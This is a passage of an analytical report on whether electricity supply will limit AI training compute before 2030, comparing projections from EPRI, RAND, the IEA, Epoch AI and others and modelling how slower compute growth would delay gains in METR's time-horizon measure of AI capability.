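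Projections for the whole AI industry differ even more. EPRI put AI's power capacity in 2025 at about 10 gigawatts worldwide, half of it in the United States, and expected more than 100 worldwide and 50 in the United States by 2030. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) projects 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 by 2030, assuming that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. Its figures grow by about 70 percent a year from 2027, the same rate as in one of EPRI's own projections, which reaches only 140 gigawatts in 2030. The gap therefore comes mainly from RAND's much faster growth before 2027. For a single site, RAND expected up to 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

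The IEA expects data centres to use much less electricity than RAND's figure implies. If RAND's 327 gigawatts ran at 70 percent of capacity on average, AI alone would use about 2,000 TWh in 2030. That is twice what the IEA's 2025 Base Case projects for all the world's data centres that year, and more than its high-growth Lift-Off Case projects for them even in 2035.

The IEA's central path to 2030 in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is close to its previous one. On this path, electricity use doubles by 2030 for all data centres and triples for AI-focused ones, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year. With EPRI's efficiency gains, the industry's computing could then grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Sales of new chip capacity have grown much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.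 Either the IEA's path is too low or many of those chips will lack power.

In 2035, the IEA's Lift-Off Case has about 2.4 times as much electricity as its Headwinds Case. If AI's efficiency and its share of electricity were the same in both, computing would also differ by a factor of 2.4. Computing that grows fourfold each year would make up that difference in about eight months, so the choice among the cases matters less than it may appear. Making it up would take much longer at the slower growth rates that a power shortage allows.

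*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates electricity use from shipments of servers and chips. In its reference case, American data centres' use rises from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The estimates deliberately exclude changes in the availability of grid power, so they show how much electricity the expected equipment would use if it could all run.

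| Source | Coverage | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | AI capacity, US | 30 GW | 47% |
| EPRI | AI capacity, US | over 50 GW | about 60% |
| EPRI | AI capacity, world | over 100 GW | about 60% |
| RAND | AI capacity, world | 327 GW | about 70% from 2027 |
| IEA | Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, world | 3 times the 2025 level | about 25% |
| Smith and colleagues | Electricity use of all data centres, US | 649 TWh (74 GW on average) | about 22% |

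### The 2024 assumptions against what companies have built

The largest sites have grown about as fast as the baseline requires. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, according to EPRI, and xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis went from 150 megawatts to 300 by May 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is 43 times the GPT-4 cluster's power after about three and a half years, or growth of roughly 2.8 times a year.

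By the formula, a site of that size could train a model with about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if the whole site ran only Nvidia's B200 chips, which are 62 percent more efficient than the H100, and used 8-bit numbers at 38 percent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the total would be half that. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, and growth of 4.2 times a year from there gives about 4 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. So the largest site had roughly enough power for the baseline, provided its owner used nearly all of it for one run. To supply 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the largest site would have to grow by a little over 50 percent a year, which is slower than its recent growth.

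Epoch's figure for total American capacity now looks low. Its starting point is close to the estimate by Smith and colleagues of 192 TWh for 2024, an average of 22 gigawatts. But their reference case grows by about 22 percent a year, while Epoch assumed 15 percent. Even at 70 percent of capacity, Epoch's 90 gigawatts would provide only about 550 TWh in 2030, about 100 TWh less than the expected equipment would use.

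Epoch probably overestimated how much of the total one developer could use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, or perhaps a tenth each. If half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, a tenth of the world total equals a fifth of the American total. A developer that devoted 80 percent of its share to one run would use 16 percent of the American total, the bottom of Epoch's range. The largest run would then get 5 gigawatts instead of 8, which is less than the 6 gigawatts the baseline needs. The 80 percent may also be too high, because Epoch AI later described AI's power use as split roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users. A company as large as Google could still reach the original 8 gigawatts, but for the others, how the power is divided matters as much as the national supply.

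Progress on efficiency is less clear. The B200's efficiency gain over the H100 works out to 27 percent a year, almost exactly what Epoch assumed. But Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, points out that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do not clearly beat the B200's generation in peak operations per joule. Their advantage comes from moving data faster, which raises utilisation in the formula rather than η. Modellers who extend the trend in peak efficiency and hold utilisation constant would misjudge such a chip.

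Equipment and construction have taken longer than Epoch assumed. In 2024 it reported that transformers took up to two years to arrive and that developers could build gas plants in under two. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, reports waits of five years or more for high-voltage transformers and more than five for large gas turbines. She also cites a Bloomberg count showing that companies had started building only a third of the 12 gigawatts of American campuses planned for 2026. EPRI's list of plans included a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, due in 2026, but in September no operating AI site had reached that size.

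Even so, the largest training run could get enough power if construction were slow across the industry. Suppose American AI capacity grew from 5 gigawatts in 2025 by only 4 gigawatts a year, a third of what companies had planned for 2026. It would reach 25 gigawatts in 2030, half of EPRI's projection. A developer that could devote 26 percent of that to one run would have 6.5 gigawatts, just enough for Epoch's baseline. If it could devote only 16 percent, it would have 4 gigawatts, which is too little.

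### A cap, slower growth or late delivery

Modellers can represent a power shortage by capping the power supply, limiting its growth rate, or assuming that its planned growth arrives late. Computing grows differently over time under each assumption.

In an example with invented numbers, the largest training run draws 0.25 gigawatts in year 0. In the baseline, its power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and better chips and longer runs add a factor of 1.6, so training compute grows fourfold each year. The table compares this baseline with a cap of 2 gigawatts, power growth by a factor of 1.5 each year, and a one-year delay for all new power. It shows training compute as a multiple of the year 0 level.

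| Year | Baseline | Cap of 2 GW | Slower growth | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | 52 | 33 | 102 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 134 | 191 | 1,638 |

A cap has no effect until the baseline's electricity use reaches it, which here takes a little more than two years. After that, compute grows only as fast as chips improve and training runs get longer, by a factor of 1.6 a year. The cap would hardly affect capability if AGI needed less compute than it allows, but it could delay AGI for a very long time if AGI needed much more.

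Slower growth in electricity supply reduces compute from the start, and the gap to the baseline widens every year. The limit can also be a fixed number of gigawatts added each year, for instance because factories produce only so many turbines. Adding 10 gigawatts doubles a supply of 10 gigawatts but increases a supply of 50 by only a fifth, so growth in compute gradually falls towards the rate it would have under a cap.

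When power arrives a year late, compute stays at 40 percent of the baseline but grows just as fast. Each training run happens about eight months later than in the baseline, rather than a full year, because developers can install better chips when the power arrives. If they have already bought the chips and leave them idle, the delay is closer to a year.

A delay that keeps getting longer has the same effect as slower growth. If the wait lengthens by three months each year, growth in power falls from 2.5 times a year to 2. Epoch and Horton report that waits for transformers lengthened much faster. An order from 2024 with a two-year wait arrives in 2026, while an order from 2026 with a five-year wait arrives in 2031, so two years of orders take five years to arrive. Developers can avoid part of this wait by using equipment they already have or portable gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. However,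 Horton reports that portable turbines are also taking longer to get.

Slower growth therefore seems the best assumption for the whole industry until 2030. A fixed cap suits a single site with a limited grid connection better than a country that can keep adding power plants. Growth could speed up again after 2030, since the IEA expects that investment in energy equipment and chip manufacturing could raise electricity use above its current projections. A modeller who expects this faster growth should let power grow faster than the baseline for some years after 2030, so that computing makes up at least part of the shortfall.

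## Whether electricity is the limit that binds first

The scarcest of power, chips, data and money sets the size of the largest possible training run. If C_power is the largest run that the available electricity would support, C_chips the largest that the available chips would support, and so on, then

C = min(C_power, C_chips, C_data, C_money)

An energy-constrained scenario differs from other slowdowns only in the years when C_power is the smallest of these limits. In any other year, more electricity would not allow more computing. When power is the smallest limit, the delay it causes depends on how far it falls below the next smallest, which would have slowed computing anyway.

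### The largest feasible run in 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that power and three other limits would each allow in 2030. The study left out investment.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP (80 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Two production steps that are hard to expand limit the supply of chips: advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and making that memory, a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In its median case, one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The baseline run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 20 million.

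Those 100 million chips would draw about 42 gigawatts if, as Epoch assumed, chips become four times as efficient as the H100. That is close to the top of Epoch's range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for the power available to one developer, so in the median case factories could make more chips than a developer could power.

The data limit follows from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters (adjustable numbers). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so D tokens support a run of 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3·D², FLOP. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than half of what the baseline requires. Epoch's limit is above the baseline because it also counts images and video, which Epoch valued at about another 400 trillion tokens.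 The amount of usable data is uncertain, and because D is squared, doubling the estimate quadruples the limit.

Latency is the most distant limit. A model processes its training data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model one layer at a time. This takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips share the work.

Epoch combined the limits using the same random sampling as for power alone. Within the power limit, it took the smaller of what electricity and the network between sites would allow, then the larger of that and what a single campus could support. For the last step, combining all four limits, it states only that together they imply runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

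The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP looks somewhat high for a combined limit. It is the midpoint of the power range on a logarithmic scale, and the smallest of four uncertain numbers tends to be lower than any given one of them. If each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the four are independent, the chance that all four allow that much compute is about one in three. The correlations in Epoch's model would raise that chance, but not above one half.

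On the same assumptions, power is the tightest limit in 59 percent of cases, chips in 23 percent, data in 18 percent and latency almost never. So Epoch was right to name power as the most likely limit, but its own ranges imply about a 40 percent chance that another limit binds first. If power were unlimited, chips would still limit the median case to 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4.5 times as much as with the power limit. At fourfold growth a year, that adds only 13 months of scaling.

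### Chips and data since 2024

Epoch assumed that each year's chips would be 44 percent faster than the previous year's, so production growth of 30 to 100 percent a year meant that new computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. This makes it more likely that power will become a limit before chip supply does.

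Memory could still become a limit before power does. When Epoch wrote, manufacturers had almost sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026 and were increasing output partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. One analyst firm expected output to grow by 45 percent a year until 2028. If chips also became 44 percent faster each year, computing could grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, or less if faster chips need more memory. Epoch's 2024 assumptions about power supported growth by a factor of 1.9 a year, while EPRI's later and higher projection supports about 2.2. Power is therefore the tighter limit under Epoch's assumptions and memory is under EPRI's projection, but the figures are too close to rank the two limits with much confidence.

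Data has become a more serious candidate for the limit that binds first. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, points out that many developers now use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models need less computing for a given quality but more data. He estimates that a very sparse one may need 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. Under the same formula, 500 trillion tokens would then support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if each token were used once. Training on the same text five times works almost as well as having five times as much, which raises the figure to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still slightly short of the baseline.

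Developers who run short of text can add video, or text generated by other models. Epoch estimated that generating the data could take about as much computing as the training itself. Doubling the computing for a run is equivalent to a six-month delay when computing grows fourfold a year. A shortage of text therefore need not stop scaling if generated data works, but Epoch considered the evidence for generated data mixed.

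### Starting from money

A training run can be feasible without anyone being willing to pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this objection to Epoch's study, but adds that the incentive to automate work is enormous, since wages make up more than half of the world's GDP.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built a model that starts from spending. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* has three scenarios for how long the surge in investment after ChatGPT continues:

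- two years, as in the dot-com boom
- five years, as with the spread of personal computers
- eight years or more, as in the Second Industrial Revolution of 1870 to 1914

The model extends the trend in developers' spending, divides it by the price of a chip to get the number of chips they buy, and multiplies that number by the power each chip draws. It counts chips in units of one H100's computing power. The price of each unit falls by 48 percent a year, and its power draw falls from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 watts in 2030. In the longest surge, developers spend 2.35 trillion dollars by 2030 and add 83.7 gigawatts to demand on the American grid.

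CSIS then compared these totals with what the economy could plausibly provide. Interest and depreciation on the data centres would come to 430 billion dollars in 2030, compared with about 7.3 trillion for all other American business. The chips would take 15 to 50 percent of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The data centres would need roughly as much power as the main Texas grid's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. CSIS concluded that money and chips were manageable and that power was the most serious obstacle.

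This conclusion is a judgement about the results, not an output of the model. The model calculates how much power developers would want but does not estimate how much utilities could supply. Its price for computing also includes savings from better algorithms, so some of the "chips" it counts are software improvements. However, spending has already reached the scale of the model's most aggressive scenario. Horton cites an estimate that AI companies spend 800 billion dollars a year on data centres. At that rate, three years of spending would exceed CSIS's total for the period to 2030, although the estimate covers the world and CSIS's model covers only the United States.

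### Longer waits at larger scales

Investors may slow down even if they can afford to continue. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argue that nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in computing at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger investments need things that take longer to build.

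| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

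Overall, each tenfold increase adds about a year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and that total was growing 2.2 times a year, so it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves that date to around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because the extra waits accumulate, even though going from 15 billion dollars to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases. If growing 2.2-fold takes one year now and about four months longer with each repetition, the five or so repetitions take about ten years instead of five. The result depends heavily on the length of the extra wait. Edelman and Ho think an extra wait of four months per tenfold increase is also plausible, in which case the trillion-dollar stock would arrive around 2032.

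Edelman and Ho consider several objections to their prediction of a slowdown. Developers can build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. They can apply for permits before they have the money. Better benchmarks could show investors the value of a system before its developer deploys it. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but mainly in the growth of a company's total computing. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that computing.

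Power is only one of several causes of this slowdown, and at the largest scale new chip factories have the longest lead time in the table. Horton reports waits of five years or more for high-voltage transformers, which would give electrical equipment an equally long lead time.

### When spending stops growing

Nesov expects money to run out before electricity does. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between the system used for GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Falling prices account for a factor of only 1.4 a year, and the rest came from higher spending. The Abilene system costs 22 to 28 billion dollars. If the trend continued, the largest system would cost 140 billion dollars in 2028 and 770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system just about plausible and the 2030 system very unlikely, unless AI has become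 a transformative commercial success by then.

If spending on the largest system stops growing, its computing power can grow only as fast as the price of computing falls. Nesov calculates that the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat, until about 2050.

Readers of Nesov's post objected that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink in a slowdown, making computing cheaper. He replied that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. In another estimate from the discussion, computing grows by a factor of 1.56 a year after the slowdown because factories would still expand, which would shorten the 22 years to 17.

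On a chart of computing, this slowdown looks much like one caused by a power shortage, but it affects electricity demand differently. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 percent a year, about as fast as their price-performance. A developer with a constant budget would therefore buy 1.4 times as much computing each year and need roughly the same amount of power to run it. Utilities would have time to catch up, and power would soon stop being the limit.

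Money probably won't stop Epoch's baseline before 2030, though it could stop a faster one. Epoch's study estimated that the chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around 200 billion dollars, and Nesov's system for 2030 is much larger. Mills (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend 7.6 trillion dollars on AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031, or nearly 1.3 trillion a year. A 200-billion-dollar system would fit within that, but one costing 770 billion would take about 60 percent of a year's spending by the entire industry.

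### The evidence for a power limit in 2026

The clearest sign that power binds first would be chips sitting idle for lack of electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* claims this is already happening at the largest cloud companies, and that new data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation* calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress. Outsiders cannot easily check how many chips are idle, or for how long.

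*The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026) describes the evidence behind Goldman Sachs's October 2026 warning. Power plants and storage projects with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, more than twice the grid's current capacity. The median project takes about five years from application to operation. Since January, developers have cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects.

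Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Many projects in the queue will never be built, so its length is a poor guide to future supply. Epoch's 2024 study and CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* had already reported waits of about five years. Goldman links 76 of the 86 cancelled or delayed projects directly to local opposition, and a town with plenty of electricity may still refuse a data centre because of its noise or water use. Horton reports a moratorium on new data centres in New York State and a proposal in Congress for a national one. A modeller who treats these political limits as a shortage of power would wrongly conclude that more power plants could remove them.

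Requests for connections exaggerate demand in a similar way. According to S&P Global (2026), the utility Dominion Energy has 70 gigawatts of pending requests from data centres, three times as much as in early 2025. All the data centres in the United States had a capacity of only about 40 gigawatts in 2024, so developers seem unlikely to build all 70 in one utility's territory. Waiting times are better evidence. They now exceed six years in the busiest markets, while in 2024 Epoch gave an average of five years for connecting new power plants.

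### Ways around the grid

The main argument against a power limit is that electricity costs little compared with chips. In Epoch's 2024 calculation, an H100 cost about $30,000, and enough gas-fired capacity to run it cost between $1,500 and $4,000. Since the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year, an H100 that sits idle for a year loses more than $8,000 in value. A developer with idle chips should therefore be willing to pay for its own power plant, even at twice the usual price.

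Ostrovsky (2026), in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, uses this argument to conclude that American power supply will "probably" keep up. He notes that US electricity production has been flat for decades because demand was flat, so the trend is weak evidence of how fast production could grow. Developers have turned to on-site gas turbines, which xAI used to bring 140 megawatts online within its 122-day build.

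Data centres could also use less power when the grid is busiest. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for a few hours of peak demand. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent during those peaks, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. S&P Global reports that a system from Nvidia has reduced consumption by 25 percent when the grid was strained, without interrupting critical work. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

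Horton replies that money cannot buy equipment nobody has made yet. Large private power networks need the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid. She accepts that solar panels and batteries can quickly supply a 100-megawatt site, but not one of a gigawatt or more. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about expanding. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005. Demand then fell, and the transformer maker ABB closed factories and cut a tenth of the jobs in that business.

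The largest sites have so far escaped these waits. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Smaller developers may be waiting while the leaders go ahead. If so, the shortage affects how widely people can use AI more than it affects when the first AGI arrives.

### Local delays and a national ceiling

A developer facing a seven-year wait for power in Northern Virginia can build elsewhere or spread a training run over several sites, so the wait does not delay AGI by seven years. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, the finance researcher Juan Arismendi-Zambrano attributes the shortage less to an absolute lack of electricity than to local bottlenecks, where data centres arrive faster than grid upgrades and permits. A scenario should treat a local bottleneck as a delay at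 one site, and lower the growth rate for all sites only if the shortage is national.

An American power shortage could delay American developers without delaying the first AGI by as much, because AGI could be developed in a country with more available power. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that electricity isn't a question for AI in China, where demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption. Epoch noted that developers might prefer other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, if power were easier to get there.

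A national limit on electricity seems unlikely to stop the largest training run before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, judges that the American build-out can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so energy will probably not prevent scaling this decade. However, the 2025 edition expected the largest runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 gigawatts, while the 2026 edition gives 4 to 16, so 10 gigawatts would cover the middle of the new range but not the top.

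The national totals support the same conclusion. EPRI projects that American AI capacity will grow by an average of 9 gigawatts a year until 2030. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 gigawatts by 2030 would require 19 gigawatts a year. The United States added about twice that much power plant capacity each year in the early 2000s, so it can build enough, although the plants and their connections may be late.

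After 2030, the power required is far harder to supply. Horton calculates that continuing at EPRI's growth rate would require 500 gigawatts for data centres by 2035. Running all year, those data centres would use about 4,400 TWh, slightly more than the whole country generated in 2023. They would need 90 gigawatts of new supply every year, more than double the pace of the early 2000s. On-site gas turbines and flexible demand could postpone the problem by a year or two, but they could not supply most of that amount.

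Developers would need 500 gigawatts only if they could pay for the chips to use it. At Epoch's 2024 prices, the chips for the 450 gigawatts added after 2030 would cost about $7.7 trillion, or perhaps half that at the prices Epoch expected for 2030. Companies will spend that much only if AI earns enough to justify it. Otherwise, Nesov's slowdown comes first and demand for power levels off. An energy-constrained scenario for the 2030s therefore has to assume that AI is a great commercial success before it reaches the threshold for AGI.

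It also has to assume that power companies did not prepare for that success. Transformers take five years to arrive, so orders placed over the next few years will largely determine how much power is available in the early 2030s. Utilities and manufacturers have to place those orders before they know whether the demand will last.

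## How slower computing growth delays capability

A power shortage slows the growth of computing. To estimate how much this delays AGI, a modeller needs to know how capability responds. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derived a rule that the exponential growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of computing. If computing grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

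### Deriving the rule

The model has two equations. The first is Y = F(AC), which links the time horizon Y to the algorithmic multiplier A and training compute C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of research and describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. λ (lambda) measures how much their progress speeds up with more compute, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation does not include the number of researchers.

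Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of E. At computing's current growth rate, half of any adjustment to a new rate of algorithmic improvement takes months, and Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient each year if experimental compute quadruples annually, but 1.9 times if it doubles.

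With g for growth rates on a logarithmic scale, the first equation gives

g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and the algorithms stay the same. The second equation allows (λ/β) · g_E to replace g_A. If a developer also keeps the split between training and experiments constant, both grow at the same rate g as its total research computing, and

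g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The rule follows if γ is constant, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues base on two observed trends. METR's time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research computing grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. They estimated OpenAI's research computing from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the computing that serves customers. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too. F is then a power law, so a tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

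A forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β to use the rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth

OpenAI's staff and spending also grew quickly in those years, and either would fit a steady trend about as well as computing does, so the two regularities do not prove that computing drove the horizon. That causal claim comes from the equations and depends on how accurate they are.

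### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of computing should fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Families with different algorithms should have lines of the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each a family of models of several sizes trained by nearly the same methods.

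The time horizons for Llama come from running METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. Those for Qwen were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope was fitted to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, this slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (the R-squared).

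Horizons levelled off among the largest models, falling below the fitted line. The training data may be the cause. Meta trained Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had much less data for its size than the smallest. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least that could have produced the same training loss (its error in predicting text), given the best balance of data and parameters. R-squared rose to 0.949, though some levelling-off remained. The slope γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

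This evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated time horizons for Qwen using a method described in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When only an overall benchmark score is available, the researcher assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks, then finds the horizon that would produce the score. The errors can be large when that horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. This is most likely for the smallest and largest models, which have the most influence on the slope.

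The test also covers only the first equation. Whitfill and colleagues checked the rate of algorithmic progress by using the growth in METR's horizons to estimate it, and found that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. This estimate agrees well with an earlier study of language models, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37 times. A precise figure still would not show whether the progress came from computing or from people.

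### The delays under OpenAI's spending projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing until 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing each dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's computing stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They call the scenario primarily illustrative.

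In the projection with slower computing growth, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. A one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by only two years.

A slowdown delays higher thresholds longer because more of the progress toward them remains when it starts. Suppose it starts at the beginning of 2028, when the trend is two years away from a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability. If the slowdown delays that milestone by four years, the remaining two years of progress take six, so growth has fallen to a third of its old rate. METR found that 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, a lag of about 16 months at one doubling every seven months. The one-month horizon at 80 percent is therefore 3.3 years away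 when the slowdown starts. At a third of the speed, reaching it takes ten years, a delay of almost seven.

Without a slowdown, the choice of success rate affects the extrapolated date much less. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, raising the rate from 50 to 80 percent moves the date by a few months on the recent trend and by around a year on the long-run trend.

The delays are longer if extra computing brings diminishing returns, and the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence that it does. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope fall as compute rises, the fit improved to an R-squared of 0.972, and the delay for the one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Their main results are therefore a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and an upper bound if they increase.

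### From power growth to doubling time

The slowdown in OpenAI's projection comes from its budget, but the same rule applies to an electricity shortage because it requires only the growth rates of computing with and without the shortage. For a developer's total research computing, the growth rate is the growth in power multiplied by the growth in operations per joule. The length of training runs doesn't affect this rate, because the developer's chips run all year whatever it uses them for.

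In a hypothetical example, a developer's power doubles each year and its hardware becomes 1.28 times as efficient, so its computing grows by a factor of 2.56 a year. A shortage then slows the growth in power to a factor of 1.3 a year, which slows the growth in computing to a factor of 1.66. The horizon's doubling time is multiplied by ln 2.56 / ln 1.66, or about 1.85, so it rises from four months to about 7.4. Growing the horizon from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings, which now last 25 months instead of 13.5.

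The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column starts from 3.1 hours, the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to one month at 50% | Time to one month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.56 times | 4 months | 13.5 months | 23 months |
| 1.6 times | 2.05 times | 5.2 months | 18 months | 30 months |
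| 1.3 times | 1.66 times | 7.4 months | 25 months | 42 months |
| none | 1.28 times | 15.2 months | 52 months | 88 months |

The delay depends as much on when the shortage starts as on how severe it is. If power growth falls to 1.3 times a year immediately, the 50 percent milestone comes about a year late and the 80 percent milestone 19 months late. If it falls a year from now, the delays are about one month and nine months. They are shorter because by then the 50 percent milestone is close and just over half the progress needed for the 80 percent milestone has been made.

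The exact rate of hardware improvement makes little difference. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study of AI supercomputers that put the rate at 1.34 times a year, which would shorten the constrained doubling time only from 7.4 months to 7.1.

A shortage makes the date more uncertain as well as later, because the same error in the starting horizon shifts the date further when horizons double more slowly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. METR's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months on the baseline and 9 on the constrained path.

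### Whether research needs computing or people

The most questionable assumption is that computing is the only limit on algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity, and it rules out software-driven acceleration, in which AI systems speed up research without a matching rise in computing. They say their rule holds only until such an acceleration begins.

An appendix relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers. It replaces E in the second equation with E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α (alpha) is the weight of their labour, estimated at about 0.67. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, halving the growth of computing reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly, regardless of the number of researchers.

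Faster hiring would help more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3 times a year. If staff grows at that rate and computing would otherwise quadruple each year, halving the growth of computing reduces the growth in the horizon by only about 38 percent. Whitfill and colleagues note that the original rule still holds if hiring slows along with computing, which they find plausible because the same investment pays for both. That assumption fits a shortage of money better than a shortage of electricity, because a developer with money it cannot spend on powered chips could hire more people.

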